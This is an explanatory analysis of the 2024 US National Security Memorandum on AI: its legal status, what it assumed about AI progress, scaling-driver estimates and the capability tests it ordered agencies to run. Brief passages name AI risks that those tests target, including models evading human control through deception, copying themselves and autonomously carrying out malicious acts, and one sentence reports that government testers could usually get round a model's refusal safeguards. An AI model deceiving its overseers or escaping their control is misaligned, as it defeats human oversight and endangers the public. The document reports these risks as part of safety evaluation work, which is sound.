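# What the October 2024 US National Security Memorandum on AI Assumed About Frontier AI

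## What was the October 2024 memorandum on AI?

National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25) is a directive on artificial intelligence that President Joe Biden signed on 24 October 2024. It told the US military, the intelligence agencies and several civilian departments to support the American AI industry and use its most advanced systems, with safeguards. No earlier president had issued a national security memorandum on AI. Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, called it the country's "first-ever strategy" for using the technology and managing its risks (*Remarks by APNSA Jake Sullivan on AI and National Security*, 2024). The White House published a companion document the same day, the Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security (the Framework), which sets out how agencies may and may not use AI. President Donald Trump rescinded and replaced the memorandum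 in June 2026.

An order to prepare for a technology makes sense only given assumptions about what that technology can do or will soon be able to do. NSM-25 states some of these assumptions, and readers have to infer the rest from its orders.

### What kind of document it is

A national security memorandum is a written instruction from the president to executive branch officials. The Congressional Research Service's *Presidential Directives* (2019) divides national security directives into discussion papers, which the president and senior advisers use among themselves, and decision documents, which set policy. NSM-25 is a decision document. The name of these directives varies by president. George W. Bush issued National Security Presidential Directives, Barack Obama issued Presidential Policy Directives, and Trump issued National Security Presidential Memoranda in both of his terms.

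Calling the document a memorandum does not change its legal effect. The Justice Department's *Legal Effectiveness of a Presidential Directive, as Compared to an Executive Order* (2000) concluded that a directive has the same legal effect as an executive order, because that effect depends on the substance of the president's decision rather than the form of the document. The Constitution mentions neither type of directive. Their force comes from the president's authority to manage the executive branch, which Americans have generally accepted since George Washington's time, according to the Congressional Research Service.

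Biden addressed NSM-25 to 26 officials, from the Vice President to the director of the Defense Intelligence Agency. In many of its operative sentences, a named agency "shall" do something within a set number of days. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) sets deadlines ranging from 30 days, for a working group on buying AI, to 540 days, for guidance on biological and chemical research done by computer. It relies on reporting for compliance, and required the heads of the State, Defense, Commerce and Energy departments and three other bodies to report to the president on their work within 270 days, and then every year for at least five years.

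The memorandum's orders are subject to existing law and to the funding Congress provides, and nobody can sue the government for failing to carry them out. The rules on how agencies use AI cover the intelligence agencies and any other agency that uses AI as part of a national security system, which the law firm Covington describes as, broadly, an information system for intelligence, military command, weapons or classified material. The memorandum gave private companies no new duties. It made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the government's main contact for AI developers, but the institute's testing of their models was to be voluntary.

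A later president can undo all this alone. The Justice Department's view is that a directive stays in force after the administration that issued it ends, until a president acts. Zach Shaw's *The National Security Memo on AI* (2025), written before Trump returned to office, describes two ways he could undo the memorandum. He could issue a new memorandum or executive order cancelling all or part of it without Congress's permission, or he could informally tell agency heads to stop carrying out parts of it and complete the paperwork later. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by the Congressional Research Service, records that on 20 January 2025 Trump rescinded the executive order under which officials had written NSM-25. NSM-25 itself remained formally in force for more than sixteen months longer, until a single sentence in the White House's *National Security Presidential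 Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded it.

### Where it came from

That parent order was Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on 30 October 2023. It covered AI across the government, but section 4.8 (Federal Register, 2023) left national security to a separate document. The section required the president's national security adviser and his deputy chief of staff for policy to run an interagency process and give him a proposed memorandum within 270 days. It also required the memorandum to guide the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies in adopting AI, including practices for managing risks to people's rights and safety, and to direct action against foreign adversaries' use of AI. Because the order set some of NSM-25's contents in advance, the presence of a topic in the memorandum does not always show that the drafters had reached a new view about where AI was heading.

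The 270 days ended on 26 July 2024. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) from that day reported that agencies had completed every action due by then, and MeriTalk (2024), a news site on government technology, reported that the National Security Council had delivered the memorandum to the president. Biden's staff briefed him on AI and national security the same day, according to a White House readout (2024). He signed the memorandum ninety days later. A senior official described the effort as a policy process "over the last year or so" in the White House's *Background Press Call on the U.S. Approach* (2024), held the evening before the release. How far the text changed between July and October is not public.

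### What it contains

NSM-25 sets three objectives for the United States: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI; to have the government use powerful AI, with appropriate safeguards, for national security; and to keep building, with allies and partners, an international framework for governing AI. Each objective has its own section of orders, but the international section is little more than a page long and contains only one order, which gives the State Department 120 days to write a strategy. Most of the orders concern either the American AI industry (its talent, computing power, security and safety testing) or the government's own use of AI.

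The Framework gives the details of the second objective. It is the national security counterpart of rules that the White House Office of Management and Budget had issued in March 2024 for the rest of the government. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out in *The Biden Administration's National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* that the Framework applies to all AI, whereas the memorandum is about the most capable general-purpose models. CSIS adds that the Framework was kept separate so that officials could amend it more easily. A committee of deputies at the National Security Council could revise it without a new decision by the president. The White House's accompanying *Fact Sheet* (2024) presented regular updates as a way to keep pace with technical advances.

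There is also a classified annex, which the public has not seen.

CSIS put the memorandum at nearly 40 pages, though the public text takes up 21 in the government's official compilation of presidential documents. Shaw counted more than 80 compulsory assignments to agencies, and found the memorandum more than twice as long as any other from the Biden administration except one on critical infrastructure. Officials told CSIS that early Cold War strategy papers on nuclear weapons and space directly inspired it. One such paper was NSC-68, which in 1950 recommended a massive arms build-up in response to the Soviet nuclear programme. CSIS called the analogy imperfect, since NSM-25 proposes no such build-up, but thought it a fair guide to how important the administration considered the memorandum.

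### AI in October 2024

When Biden signed the memorandum, large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and can write, answer questions and produce computer code, were already in wide use. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022, and its competitors included Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. CSIS contrasts these models with the AI systems of the preceding decade, which tended to do one job, such as recognising faces or voices. On 12 September 2024, six weeks before the signing, OpenAI had released o1-preview, the first widely available reasoning model, meaning one trained to work through a problem at length before answering. The National Security Council had already given Biden its draft by then. Government use of AI models was at an early stage. When a reporter on the White House press call asked about commercial models making things up, an official replied that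 agencies were running pilots and experiments, partly because any new technology brings such difficulties. The AI Safety Institute had signed its first testing agreements, with two American companies, in August.

People who argued about where AI was heading used two distinct terms. **Artificial general intelligence** (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at almost any cognitive task, though definitions vary, for instance over whether the comparison is with an ordinary person or an expert. **Transformative AI** is AI that changes the economy or the balance of power on the scale of the industrial revolution. AGI is defined by what a system can do and transformative AI by its effects on the world, so one could arrive without the other. A system as able as any person might change little for years if it were very expensive to run or if institutions were slow to adopt it. A system that was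 superb at breaking into computer networks but poor at most other things might upset the balance of power without being AGI.

NSM-25 defines neither term. Its central concept is the "frontier AI model", which it defines as a general-purpose system whose performance is near the best of its time, as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments. Because this standard is relative, some model will always meet it, whether the best system available is a fluent chatbot or a machine that outperforms every human scientist. An order about frontier models therefore applies in both cases and doesn't depend on predicting which will come.

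### Forecasts, assumptions and hedges

The memorandum does not mention AGI by name, so readers have to use other evidence to infer what its drafters expected, and that evidence is easy to overinterpret.

A *forecast* is a claim that people can judge right or wrong on a stated date. An example is "By the end of 2027 an AI system will find and exploit a serious flaw in widely used software without human help."

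An *assumption* is a belief that a policy needs in order to make sense, even if nobody wrote it down. We can find one by supposing the belief is false and checking whether the policy still has a point. NSM-25 told the AI Safety Institute to seek, within 180 days, voluntary testing of at least two frontier models before their public release. This order would have been pointless if the drafters had expected progress to stop and companies to release nothing notable for a year. It therefore assumes that new models worth testing would appear within about six months, though it assumes very little about how good they would be.

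The memorandum has a category for information that would let a thief recreate a powerful AI system cheaply. Under current methods, this includes the model's weights, the numbers that a system learns in training. The memorandum adds that future methods "may rely on different" items. This wording is a *hedge*, a policy meant to work under several different futures, because it lets the definition still apply if methods change without predicting that they will.

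It is harder to tell an assumption from a hedge, because the same order can reflect either. The AI Safety Institute was to test, among other dangers, whether a model could automate the development of other dangerous models. This order shows that the drafters took the possibility seriously enough to spend some effort on it, but not how close or likely they thought it was. Testing for an unlikely danger is still worthwhile if the danger would be serious and the test takes little effort, so a government that gave it a one-in-twenty chance might have written the same sentence.

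### What the classified annex leaves unknown

The annex also limits all such inferences. The opening section of the White House text says it addresses "additional sensitive national security issues", including how to counter adversaries' use of AI, and an official said on the press call that it "primarily addresses adversary threats". The annex evidently contains its own orders, because agencies' required reports to the president also had to cover their tasks under it, so Shaw's count of more than 80 assignments can include only the public ones.

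Omissions from the public text are therefore weak evidence. If it gives no date for AGI, officials may still have had one in mind. The annex might contain an estimate of how soon a rival could field some capability, along with orders that depend on it. Public orders are stronger evidence. If an order makes sense only given a certain belief, the government was acting on that belief, whatever else it wrote in secret. Readers can thus identify some of the memorandum's assumptions, but not all of them.

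The gap probably varies by subject. Officials said that most of the memorandum was unclassified and that the annex was mainly about adversaries, so the public text is likely to be a better guide to what the drafters thought about AI in general than to what they expected of China. This judgement rests on two brief official descriptions, and better ones may not appear for a long time. The Congressional Research Service notes that national security directives can stay secret for years or decades after the administration that wrote them has left office, and that the government never declassifies some of them.

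## What did the memorandum say about the pace of AI progress?

Section 1 of NSM-25 contains nearly everything its drafters wrote publicly about the pace of AI progress. It is a policy statement of about two pages, divided into nine lettered paragraphs. It gives no orders but justifies the ones that follow, and it makes some claims much more firmly than others.

### Section 1, clause by clause

Paragraph 1(b) of the memorandum recalls that American national security institutions pioneered radar, the Global Positioning System and nuclear propulsion. Paragraph 1(c) adds AI to these examples as "an era-defining technology" with "significant and growing relevance to national security". By saying that AI "has emerged" and "has demonstrated", the memorandum presents the change as one that had already happened, which commits it to little about what would come next. "Era-defining" also describes AI's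 importance without implying how fast it would progress, since electricity defined an era but took decades to spread.

According to paragraph 1(d), recent innovations had caused "a paradigm shift within the AI field", mostly outside government. The new kind of AI depended on enormous concentrations of computing power and on expertise found largely in private companies. Large language models were the clearest example, but the memorandum described the shift as extending to a wider class of "increasingly general-purpose" systems. In *Noteworthy* (2024), a line-by-line commentary by researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, Michael Depp pointed out that the government had funded or guided most of the earlier technologies and had clearly not done so with AI. This limited what officials could know about the pace of progress, because they had no schedule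 of the kind a government programme would give them and had to ask companies or wait for their products. Paragraph 1(d) ends by telling the government to "urgently consider" how the current paradigm "could transform the national security mission".

The memorandum discusses the future of the technology itself only in section 1(e). It first says that nobody can predict technological change with certainty. It then says that the "foundational drivers" of recent progress "show little sign of abating", and lists four: algorithms, hardware, industry investment and training data. It adds that AI "under the current paradigm may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose".

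The remark about drivers is fairly confident, but it describes inputs as they stood in 2024. The sentence about capability is the memorandum's only explicit statement about AI's trajectory, and it is much weaker. It applies only "under the current paradigm", uses the word "may", and gives no date, rate or end point. Officials who expected twenty years of slow improvement and officials who expected AGI within three years could both have approved it. Sullivan's speech that day acknowledged a range of expert views, and the memorandum does not choose among them.

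Paragraph 1(g) says AI is "likely to affect almost all domains with national security significance", and that because it is becoming more general, shared systems "may" do many jobs better than the separate tools agencies had built for each one. The paragraph treats "the increasing generality of AI" as a settled fact, although two paragraphs earlier the memorandum presented its continuation as only a possibility. The two passages are consistent if 1(g) refers to the trend up to 2024. Paragraph 1(h) contains the document's plainest remark about speed, "The AI frontier is moving quickly", but draws from it only the advice that the government should follow technical developments closely.

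The table sorts these statements by how strongly the drafters put them.

| Strength | Statement | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | AI "has emerged as an era-defining technology" (1(c)) | Importance so far |
| Fact | A "paradigm shift" has occurred, mostly outside government (1(d)) | How developers build AI |
| Fact | "The AI frontier is moving quickly" (1(h)) | Speed in 2024 |
| Fact, with a qualifier | The drivers "show little sign of abating" (1(e)) | Inputs |
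| Likely | AI will affect almost all national security domains (1(g)) | Effects |
| Possible | AI "could transform the national security mission" (1(d)) | Effects |
| Possible | AI "may continue to become more powerful and general-purpose" (1(e)) | Future capability |
| Possible | Shared systems may replace many single-purpose tools (1(g)) | Government use |

The memorandum expresses the most confidence about the past and present and the least about future capability. Its strongest expression of probability is in section 3.2, which says that foreign states "almost certainly" aim to obtain the fruits of American AI work.

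Paul Scharre, the director of studies at CNAS, called paragraph 1(e) an important acknowledgement of the trend towards larger general-purpose models that need more computing power. His colleague Caleb Withers thought the trends could likely continue, giving models trained with at least 10,000 times the computing power of GPT-4 by 2030. That matches an estimate published two months before the signing by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* concluded that training runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible by 2030, compared with roughly 2 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4. Epoch expected electricity supply to be the first limit, followed by chip manufacturing. Dated estimates of the inputs were therefore available to the drafters, but they did not include any.

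### How the four drivers raise capability

Three of the drivers affect compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model. Better algorithms increase how much the model learns from each operation.

**Investment** buys chips, electricity and staff. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the cost of training the most compute-intensive models had grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. It puts the cost of GPT-4's training run at $40 million, counting energy and the value the hardware lost during the run, and the cost of buying the hardware outright at about $800 million. The memorandum refers to industry's "growing willingness" to invest. Of the four drivers, this one depends most on people's choices, because a handful of company boards could stop raising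 their budgets within a few months, while chips and algorithms improve gradually through the work of thousands of engineers and researchers.

**More efficient hardware** lets the same budget buy more operations. Cottier and colleagues used a growth rate for performance per dollar of about 1.38 times a year (0.14 orders of magnitude). Faster chips explain only part of the growth in compute. In Epoch AI's breakdown, each year chips became 1.41 times as fast, training runs used 1.69 times as many chips, and runs lasted 1.53 times as long. Using more chips for longer costs money, so most of the growth depended on investment.

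**Training data** are the examples a model learns from, and a larger model needs more of them to make use of its size. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) recounts that early guidance favoured bigger models with comparatively little data, until a 2022 study known as Chinchilla found that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to size multiplied by data, so a hundredfold increase in compute calls for about ten times as much of each. The supply of data is finite. Epoch AI's 2024 analysis estimated that the indexed web holds about 500 trillion words of unique text and will grow by only half by 2030, though images, video and machine-written text could add to the supply.

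The memorandum refers to the "expansion" of data sets, but the quality of data may matter more than the quantity. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a guide from February 2026, sets out the argument that most of the progress that researchers had credited to algorithms came from better-chosen data. One of its examples is DistilBERT, a small model that learned from a larger one and kept 97% of the larger model's abilities using 3% of the training compute. The guide accepts that the argument is plausible, but not that the numbers add up.

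Better algorithms let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. If a new training method needs a third as much compute as the old one, the developer in effect has three times the compute. Researchers call actual compute multiplied by this gain *effective compute*. At the time of drafting, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* estimated that algorithmic progress in language models was equivalent to doubling compute every 5 to 14 months, or multiplying it by 1.8 to 5.3 each year. The underlying study, Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, found that better algorithms had mattered less over the previous decade than growth in compute.

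The list omits the extra computing that a reasoning model does each time it answers a question, although o1-preview had come out six weeks before the signing. One can count this as an algorithmic improvement, as the 2026 guide does. The list also omits skilled people, even though the drafters named technical talent and computing power as "key drivers of AI progress" in section 3.1. Section 3.1's list is probably shorter because that section is about what the government could do to help. Officials can speed up visas and building permits far more easily than training algorithms.

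### What compounding does

The memorandum uses the word "compounding" only for algorithms, but the drivers of progress also compound with one another. Suppose that each year spending on training grows 2.5-fold, a dollar buys 1.35 times as many operations, and algorithms improve threefold. These round numbers are illustrative, but each is close to what researchers estimated in 2024.

2.5 × 1.35 × 3 ≈ 10

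Actual compute grows by a factor of about 3.4 a year and effective compute by a factor of about ten. After two years the developer has roughly 100 times as much effective compute, and after three years roughly 1,000 times. The calculation has no separate factor for data because compute is already the product of model size and data. If data ran short, the extra compute would improve the model less.

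Changing one number at a time shows how much each driver contributes.

| Case | Growth in effective compute per year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| All three trends continue | 10 times | about 1,000 times |
| Hardware stops improving | 7.5 times | about 420 times |
| Spending stops growing | 4 times | about 66 times |
| Algorithms stop improving | 3.4 times | about 38 times |

Effective compute keeps growing even if one of its drivers stops. This helps explain why the drafters could be fairly confident about the drivers as a group while saying they could not predict progress with certainty.

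Multiplying the factors oversimplifies progress, because it treats them as independent. Gundlach and colleagues tested this on small models by removing improvements one at a time and then together. The separate gains multiplied to 21.7 times, but the measured combined gain was 7.9 times. Some gains also depended on scale. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, needed about 8 times less compute than its predecessor to reach an easy performance target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. By their extrapolation, the transformer and the Chinchilla rebalancing together accounted for 88% of the algorithmic gains they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale. If this is right, a developer who stopped buying more compute would also lose part of the algorithmic progress, and the figure of 66 in the table is too high. In its guide, Epoch AI treats the finding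 as suggestive, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ operations and the conclusions concern models trained with 10²³.

The threefold rate for algorithms is also very uncertain. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, traces the figure to data from 2012 to 2023 and proposes 16 to 60 times a year for the period since. The guide's author guessed 10, with a range of 2 to 50, which would change the example's tenfold growth to anything from 7 to about 170 times a year. The other two inputs are easier to measure. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, has training costs rising 3.5 times a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49 times, both somewhat faster than in the example.

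### Why more compute does not tell us which abilities will appear

Effective compute measures resources, so forecasting what a model will be able to do requires estimating how much its general performance will improve with extra compute, and then what that improvement will mean for a particular task. Researchers usually measure general performance by *loss*, which is how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Loss falls smoothly as compute, data and model size grow, following well-established patterns called scaling laws. The relationship between loss and performance on particular tasks is much less reliable.

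*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks on which earlier researchers had tested models of different sizes. Performance improved smoothly and predictably on 18 of them (39%). On the other 28, performance fell as models improved, rose and then fell, was too noisy to interpret, showed no trend, or stayed flat and then jumped. Jumps are especially hard to forecast because they don't show up in results from small models. The details of a test also mattered. On one test of everyday knowledge, two research groups trained models on the same text, but performance went up and down in one group's results and improved steadily in the other's.

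Lourie and colleagues used data from only two projects and thought better methods might make such forecasts more reliable. There is also evidence that overall ability is easier to predict. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) cites work by David Owen, who could predict models' combined score on a large set of tasks from their training compute, but not their scores on individual tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) summarises research in which models with the same loss had the same capabilities, provided they had learned from the same data. A developer could use that regularity to tell that two models are equally capable, but not to predict what either can do.

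"More powerful and general-purpose" describes overall ability, which the drafters had reasonably good grounds to infer from drivers such as chips and budgets. However sure they were about those drivers, they could not have inferred that AI would be able to help design a pathogen or break into a power grid by a given year. National security officials care most about such abilities. The practical way to find out whether a new model has them is to test it, and the memorandum's safety orders rely heavily on testing.

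### What counts as a frontier model

The memorandum's definition of a "frontier AI model" also tracks progress without predicting it. The term covers general-purpose systems near the best of their day, as measured by public benchmarks or similar assessments of "reasoning, science, and overall capabilities".

The requirement of generality excludes a system that does only one thing, however well, such as a program that designs proteins. This is why, as CSIS observed, the memorandum mostly ignores the AI of 2012 to 2022. Jacob Feldgoise of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, described the memorandum's subject as increasingly large transformer-based models. That was accurate for the models of 2024, but the definition does not mention size or technical design, so it would also cover a small model of another design if it scored well enough.

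This relative standard does not go out of date, but it also does not specify a level of ability. A model that could help a hacker when it was new can still help one two years later, when it may no longer count as a frontier model. The memorandum also does not define "near", which could mean a few points on a test or a year of progress. The standard relies on public benchmarks, and Epoch AI's guide notes that models soon reach the top of them. When most systems score close to the maximum, a benchmark can no longer separate the frontier from the rest. The drafters may have foreseen this, because the memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to develop or recommend further ways of measuring general capabilities.

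The White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), under which officials wrote the memorandum, required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. A developer can calculate this figure before training starts, whereas benchmark scores come only afterwards. But a fixed threshold soon becomes outdated. The general threshold was about five times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, and with training compute growing roughly fourfold a year, leading developers would reach it a little more than a year after GPT-4. Algorithms also improve each year, so models trained with less compute than the threshold can match the previous year's models at the threshold. To account for this, the order made the threshold provisional and told the Commerce Department to update it regularly.

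The executive order also defined a "dual-use foundation model" partly by what it can do. Such a model performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's examples are helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating powerful cyber attacks, and evading human control through deception. NSM-25 adopts the order's definitions. It uses this term when directing the AI Safety Institute to write guidance for developers and warn them about dangerous findings, and when directing agencies that build such models for the public, largely from biological or chemical data, to follow the institute's guidance. The memorandum therefore does contain a standard based on absolute ability, but with no date attached.

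A later administration chose another method in Executive Order 14409, from June 2026. Whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model" under the order depends on classified tests of cyber capability, according to the Congressional Research Service. Under the White House text of the order, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify.

### What happens if the paradigm changes

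The memorandum used the word "paradigm" seven times about AI. It referred to current, previous and future paradigms, so it evidently treated the prevailing method as one stage in a longer history. Yet section 1(e) covered only AI "under the current paradigm" and did not address whether that paradigm would last, or whether a different one would bring faster or slower progress.

The memorandum mentions future paradigms only in its definition of "critical technical artifacts", its term for the secrets, such as a model's weights and sometimes its training data and code, that would let an outsider recreate the model's capabilities cheaply. Because the definition depends on what an outsider could do with the information, officials can apply it to a new kind of AI without waiting for an amendment. The memorandum directs the committee that screens foreign investments to consider whether a buyer would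 gain access to these artifacts.

Other parts of the memorandum depend more on the current method. Section 3.1 states that "the current paradigm of AI development depends heavily on computational resources", and concludes that the United States must keep building the most advanced AI chips and data centres. A method that needed far less computing power would undermine that conclusion, but not the more carefully hedged definition of the critical technical artifacts that the government should protect.

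### Words and dates that are missing

The full public text of the memorandum does not contain the terms "AGI", "artificial general intelligence", "superintelligence" or "transformative", though the verb "transform" appears in 1(d). It does not compare AI's overall ability with that of people, or give a date by which AI was expected to have any particular capability.

The dates and periods in the orders are deadlines for officials. "Near-future" appears three times, always in the phrase "current and near-future AI systems" and in the part of the memorandum about testing and risk. A year earlier, the executive order used a similar idea when it told the Energy Department to build tools for assessing "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities. Neither document specifies how many months or years these terms cover. "Soon" appears once, in a warning that competitors "may soon devote resources"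 to AI that American developers could not match without government help.

The agencies were to report to the president every year until at least mid-2030, the longest period in the memorandum. Withers had predicted that in 2030 there would be models with 10,000 times the training compute of GPT-4.

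## Which AI capabilities did its orders to agencies prepare for?

Section 1 of NSM-25 assumes very little about what AI would be able to do. The orders in sections 3 and 4 assume more, because officials cannot test for an ability, or plan a computing centre around one, without some idea of what it is. Some orders assume abilities that models already had in October 2024, and others assume abilities that models had only in part.

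### What the AI Safety Institute had to test for

Section 3.3 of the White House text gave the AI Safety Institute 180 days to pursue voluntary testing of at least two frontier models before their release. The testers were to assess whether a model could:

- aid offensive cyber operations
- speed up the development of biological or chemical weapons
- carry out malicious behaviour autonomously
- automate the development and deployment of other models with such capabilities

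The institute could add further risks. Before a model's release, it was to share its findings and any suitable fixes with the developer and the president's national security adviser.

The memorandum uses the verbs "aid" and "accelerate" for cyber attacks and weapons. These verbs imply a person who supplies the intention and much of the work, so testers would have to find out how much further that person gets with the model than without it. "Autonomously carry out" and "automate" require more of the model, which would have to complete a long series of steps with nobody directing it.

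Most of these categories were already in use. In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), a set of voluntary commitments from that July, AI companies promised to test their models for weapons risks, hacking ability and the capacity to copy themselves. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register) then required developers of the largest models to report their test results, including any on "self-replication or propagation". In May 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) built a risk framework around autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning research. The memorandum's drafters could have assembled their list from such documents. Including it shows that they took the frontier companies' worries seriously, but is weaker evidence that they had made their own judgement about when these capabilities would arrive.

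The order to test two models in six months required little more than the institute had already arranged to do. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, noted that the institute already had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The institute and its British counterpart had also tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the company released it on 22 October 2024, two days before Biden signed the memorandum.

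NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* summarises the results. (NIST, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, was the AI Safety Institute's parent body.) They are a fair guide to what officials could have known about these dangers at the time. The model solved 32.5% of 40 public cybersecurity challenges in the American tests, and 36% of the tasks set at the level of a "cybersecurity apprentice" in the British tests. On multiple-choice questions about practical biology research, its scores were mostly far below those of human experts, but with specialist software it beat the experts at interpreting DNA and protein sequences. Both institutes could usually get round the safeguards meant to make the model refuse harmful requests.

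The full technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) has no separate section on chemical weapons or autonomous malicious behaviour. The memorandum called for more on those two subjects than the institutes had yet published.

### AI that develops other AI

The item about automating the development of other models is the closest the public text comes to describing AI that builds AI. Section 1(e) lists better algorithms among the drivers of progress, and in 2024 human researchers developed those algorithms. If models took over much of the research, each improvement in the models would speed up the search for the next one. Many forecasts that transformative AI will arrive suddenly depend on this loop, often called recursive self-improvement.

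The order is narrower than that, because "such capabilities" refers to the dangerous abilities earlier in the list. The testers were therefore looking for a model that could, for example, produce a hacking model. US AISI and UK AISI explain in their report that a general-purpose model might be unable to help with a cyber attack but still able to help someone develop a specialised model that can. A developer could therefore release such a general-purpose model after it passed every direct test of hacking ability. The institutes also justified the tests more broadly, saying that measuring automated AI development helps people understand AI progress in general.

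The two concerns are hard to separate in practice, because preparing data, running experiments and repairing a failed training run are useful for building both a hacking model and a better chatbot.

The American testers measured these skills with nine machine learning tasks, one of which was to train a program to identify marine animals in underwater photographs. On a scale where the starting program scored 0% and the best human result scored 100%, the upgraded Claude averaged 57% over five attempts at each task, which was not a statistically significant improvement on the previous version. The British testers set longer tasks. Claude fixed the bugs in a training run, which takes an expert one to two hours, in one attempt in ten, and it never managed a six-hour task that involved removing duplicates from a large data set. Models in October 2024 could therefore improve a small existing system,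 but they were far from able to do a researcher's job.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), which took effect nine days before the signing, had already defined a worrying level of capability. A model would reach this threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, or dramatically speed up the growth of effective compute. Biden's order contains no such threshold, so an official who received a score of 57% would have had to decide alone whether it was alarming.

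The wording suggests that expectations had risen. The official lists of 2023 mentioned a model copying itself, which requires its weights and a computer to run them on, while the 2024 list mentioned a model developing other models, which also requires engineering skill. The change may only reflect what companies had begun to put in their own policies, but by October 2024 the US government considered automated AI development worth testing for within six months.

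### Tests that needed secrets

The institute's tests were unclassified, which limited what they could cover. To check a model's answers about nuclear weapons, testers need to know the correct ones, and many of those are secret. Biden therefore gave some of the testing to agencies that hold this information.

The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and protects government networks, had 120 days to develop "rapid systematic classified testing" of how far models could add to cyber threats. The Energy Department had the same deadline to seek a similar capability for nuclear and radiological risks, working mainly through the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons. The department was to complete its first evaluation of a frontier model by day 180, and within 30 days of receiving the model. The NNSA was to test the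 model as supplied and, where appropriate, after *fine-tuning* (further training on selected material). A model may do better after fine-tuning, so testing only the standard version could understate what a determined user would get out of it.

The order to the Energy Department is unusually detailed. It calls for automated tests that officials would update regularly, a way for experts to probe models by hand, and legal and technical arrangements for moving companies' models quickly into secure facilities. A few specialists with a list of questions could have tested one important model every two years, so the emphasis on speed and automation makes more sense if officials expected a steady stream of new models. That was already the situation in 2024, when Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June and an upgraded version in October, and OpenAI released o1-preview in September.

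This work had also begun before the order. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), the NNSA had been testing Claude models since April 2024. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. It did not disclose the findings. The pilot was due to run until February 2025, the month the Energy Department's 120 days ended.

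The department's yearly report on nuclear risk was to recommend any steps needed to protect "restricted data", a legal category of nuclear secrets. The memorandum evidently allowed that a commercial model might disclose such secrets.

The memorandum set a slower timetable for biology and chemistry, described in the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Summary of Biosecurity Provisions in the October 2024 National Security Memorandum* (2024). Agencies had 210 days to write a plan for classified tests of whether models could worsen biological and chemical threats, and the Energy Department had 270 days to start a pilot project with facilities suitable for such tests. The plan had to consider how to keep anyone from mistaking the tests for work on offensive weapons. Within 240 days, agencies developing AI trained on biological or chemical data were to support the use of AI for defence,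 such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing medical countermeasures.

Biology probably got a slower timetable because the agencies responsible for it still needed a plan, while the NNSA already had a testing programme and the NSA already had an AI Security Center. Officials are unlikely to have thought biology less dangerous or the danger more distant, since Executive Order 14110 had, a year earlier, given biological weapons "a particular focus" among the weapons that AI might help people make.

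### General ability and "near-future" systems

The AI Safety Institute also had 180 days to develop or recommend ways of measuring models' abilities in science, mathematics, coding and general reasoning. None of these abilities is dangerous in itself, but the order assumes they are "likely to have a bearing" on national security. That assumption is reasonable, although a model's general ability poorly predicts how well it will do on any particular task.

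US AISI and UK AISI had already run out of useful benchmarks in one part of biology, because models scored at or near the level of human experts on many tests of textbook knowledge. US AISI therefore turned to practical research questions.

The memorandum apparently assumed that models would keep improving. The phrase "current and near-future AI systems" introduces both the institute's tasks and the classified tests. Testers can't test a system that doesn't exist yet, so in practice the phrase is about how to design tests. The tests need questions too hard for today's models, and testers can look for hints of what the next model will do by giving the present one better tools or extra training. Claude's results on DNA and protein sequences, with and without specialist software, are a small example of this approach.

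OpenAI released o1 on 5 December 2024, six weeks after the signing. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* reports that o1 solved 45% of the same 40 cybersecurity challenges, including three in cryptography that none of the comparison models could solve, but did no better than earlier models on the nine machine learning tasks. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* records that by 2025 models had begun to complete cyber tasks that usually require ten or more years of experience. A reader in October 2024 who took "near-future" to mean the next year or two of releases would have had to prepare for models with these cyber capabilities.

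### Orders that assume large, general-purpose models

Other orders prepared for large, versatile models, with little mention of danger. The Defense Department, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies were to consider large-scale AI whenever they planned, built or renovated computing facilities. Where appropriate, they were to design facilities that could run frontier AI for scientific research and intelligence analysis. Computing centres take years to plan and build, and they stay in use for years afterwards. The order would make little sense if the memorandum had assumed that frontier models would soon stop being useful or become small enough to run on an ordinary office computer.

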